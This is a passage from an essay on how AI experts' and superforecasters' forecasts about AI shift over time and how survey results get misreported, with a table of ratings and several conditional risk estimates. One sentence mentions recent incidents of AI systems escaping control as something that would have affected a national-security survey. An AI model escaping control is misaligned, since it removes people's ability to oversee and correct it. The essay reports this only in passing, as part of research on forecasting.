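The groups' track records haven't shown which was right either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall.

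### The same people, nine months later

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, comes closer to the study that is needed because it surveys the same AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium.

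| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Three-quarters of people stayed within one point of their first answer, and almost as many of the rest lowered their answer as raised it. The public, who presumably depend most on the press for what they know about AI, changed least. We would expect them to change most if coverage were the main influence, though they may also have seen less of it.

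The experts had plenty of other reasons to change their views. In the same survey, they predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, on a survey of national security specialists, quotes its lead author as sure that recent incidents of AI escaping control would have influenced the answers if they had happened in time. When an expert revises a forecast after such an event, the event changed her mind, even if she read about it in a newspaper.

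The panel's results are easy to misreport, sometimes because of how the institute summarizes them. Its summary gives experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a similar complaint about an earlier round in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), objecting that the institute's blog post called its forecasters "bullish" about AI while the full report was more cautious.

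The panel's estimates of danger depend just as heavily on their conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The same experts gave a 62% chance of a "major" AI-driven harm event by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A careless journalist could report 2%, 10% or 62% as the chance of an AI disaster.

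### What nobody has measured

None of these studies recorded what the experts had read, or showed some experts a news story and others nothing, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the public. Both rounds of the panel described above also finished before the September coverage.

A survey reported in November 2026 may not fill that gap. Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. The difference may reflect a large change in opinion, but the 2023 question offered five speeds and no option to stop, and by November 2026 researchers had also seen the attack on Hugging Face and three years of rapid progress.

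There is least evidence about whether misquoted experts stop speaking publicly. In the best-known cases, Hinton and Bengio both corrected the press in May 2023 and kept giving interviews. Experts who did stop would be hard to identify because they would no longer appear in coverage. The closest data come from the 2024 AI Impacts survey, which invited people who declined to take part to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present ones. Like Dietterich, these two seem to have stayed out partly because of how others would use the results.

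The monthly panel's organizers could test the other two paths without much extra work. They would need to ask members which recent warnings they had seen, and to show a random half of the members a famous colleague's estimate before they gave their own.
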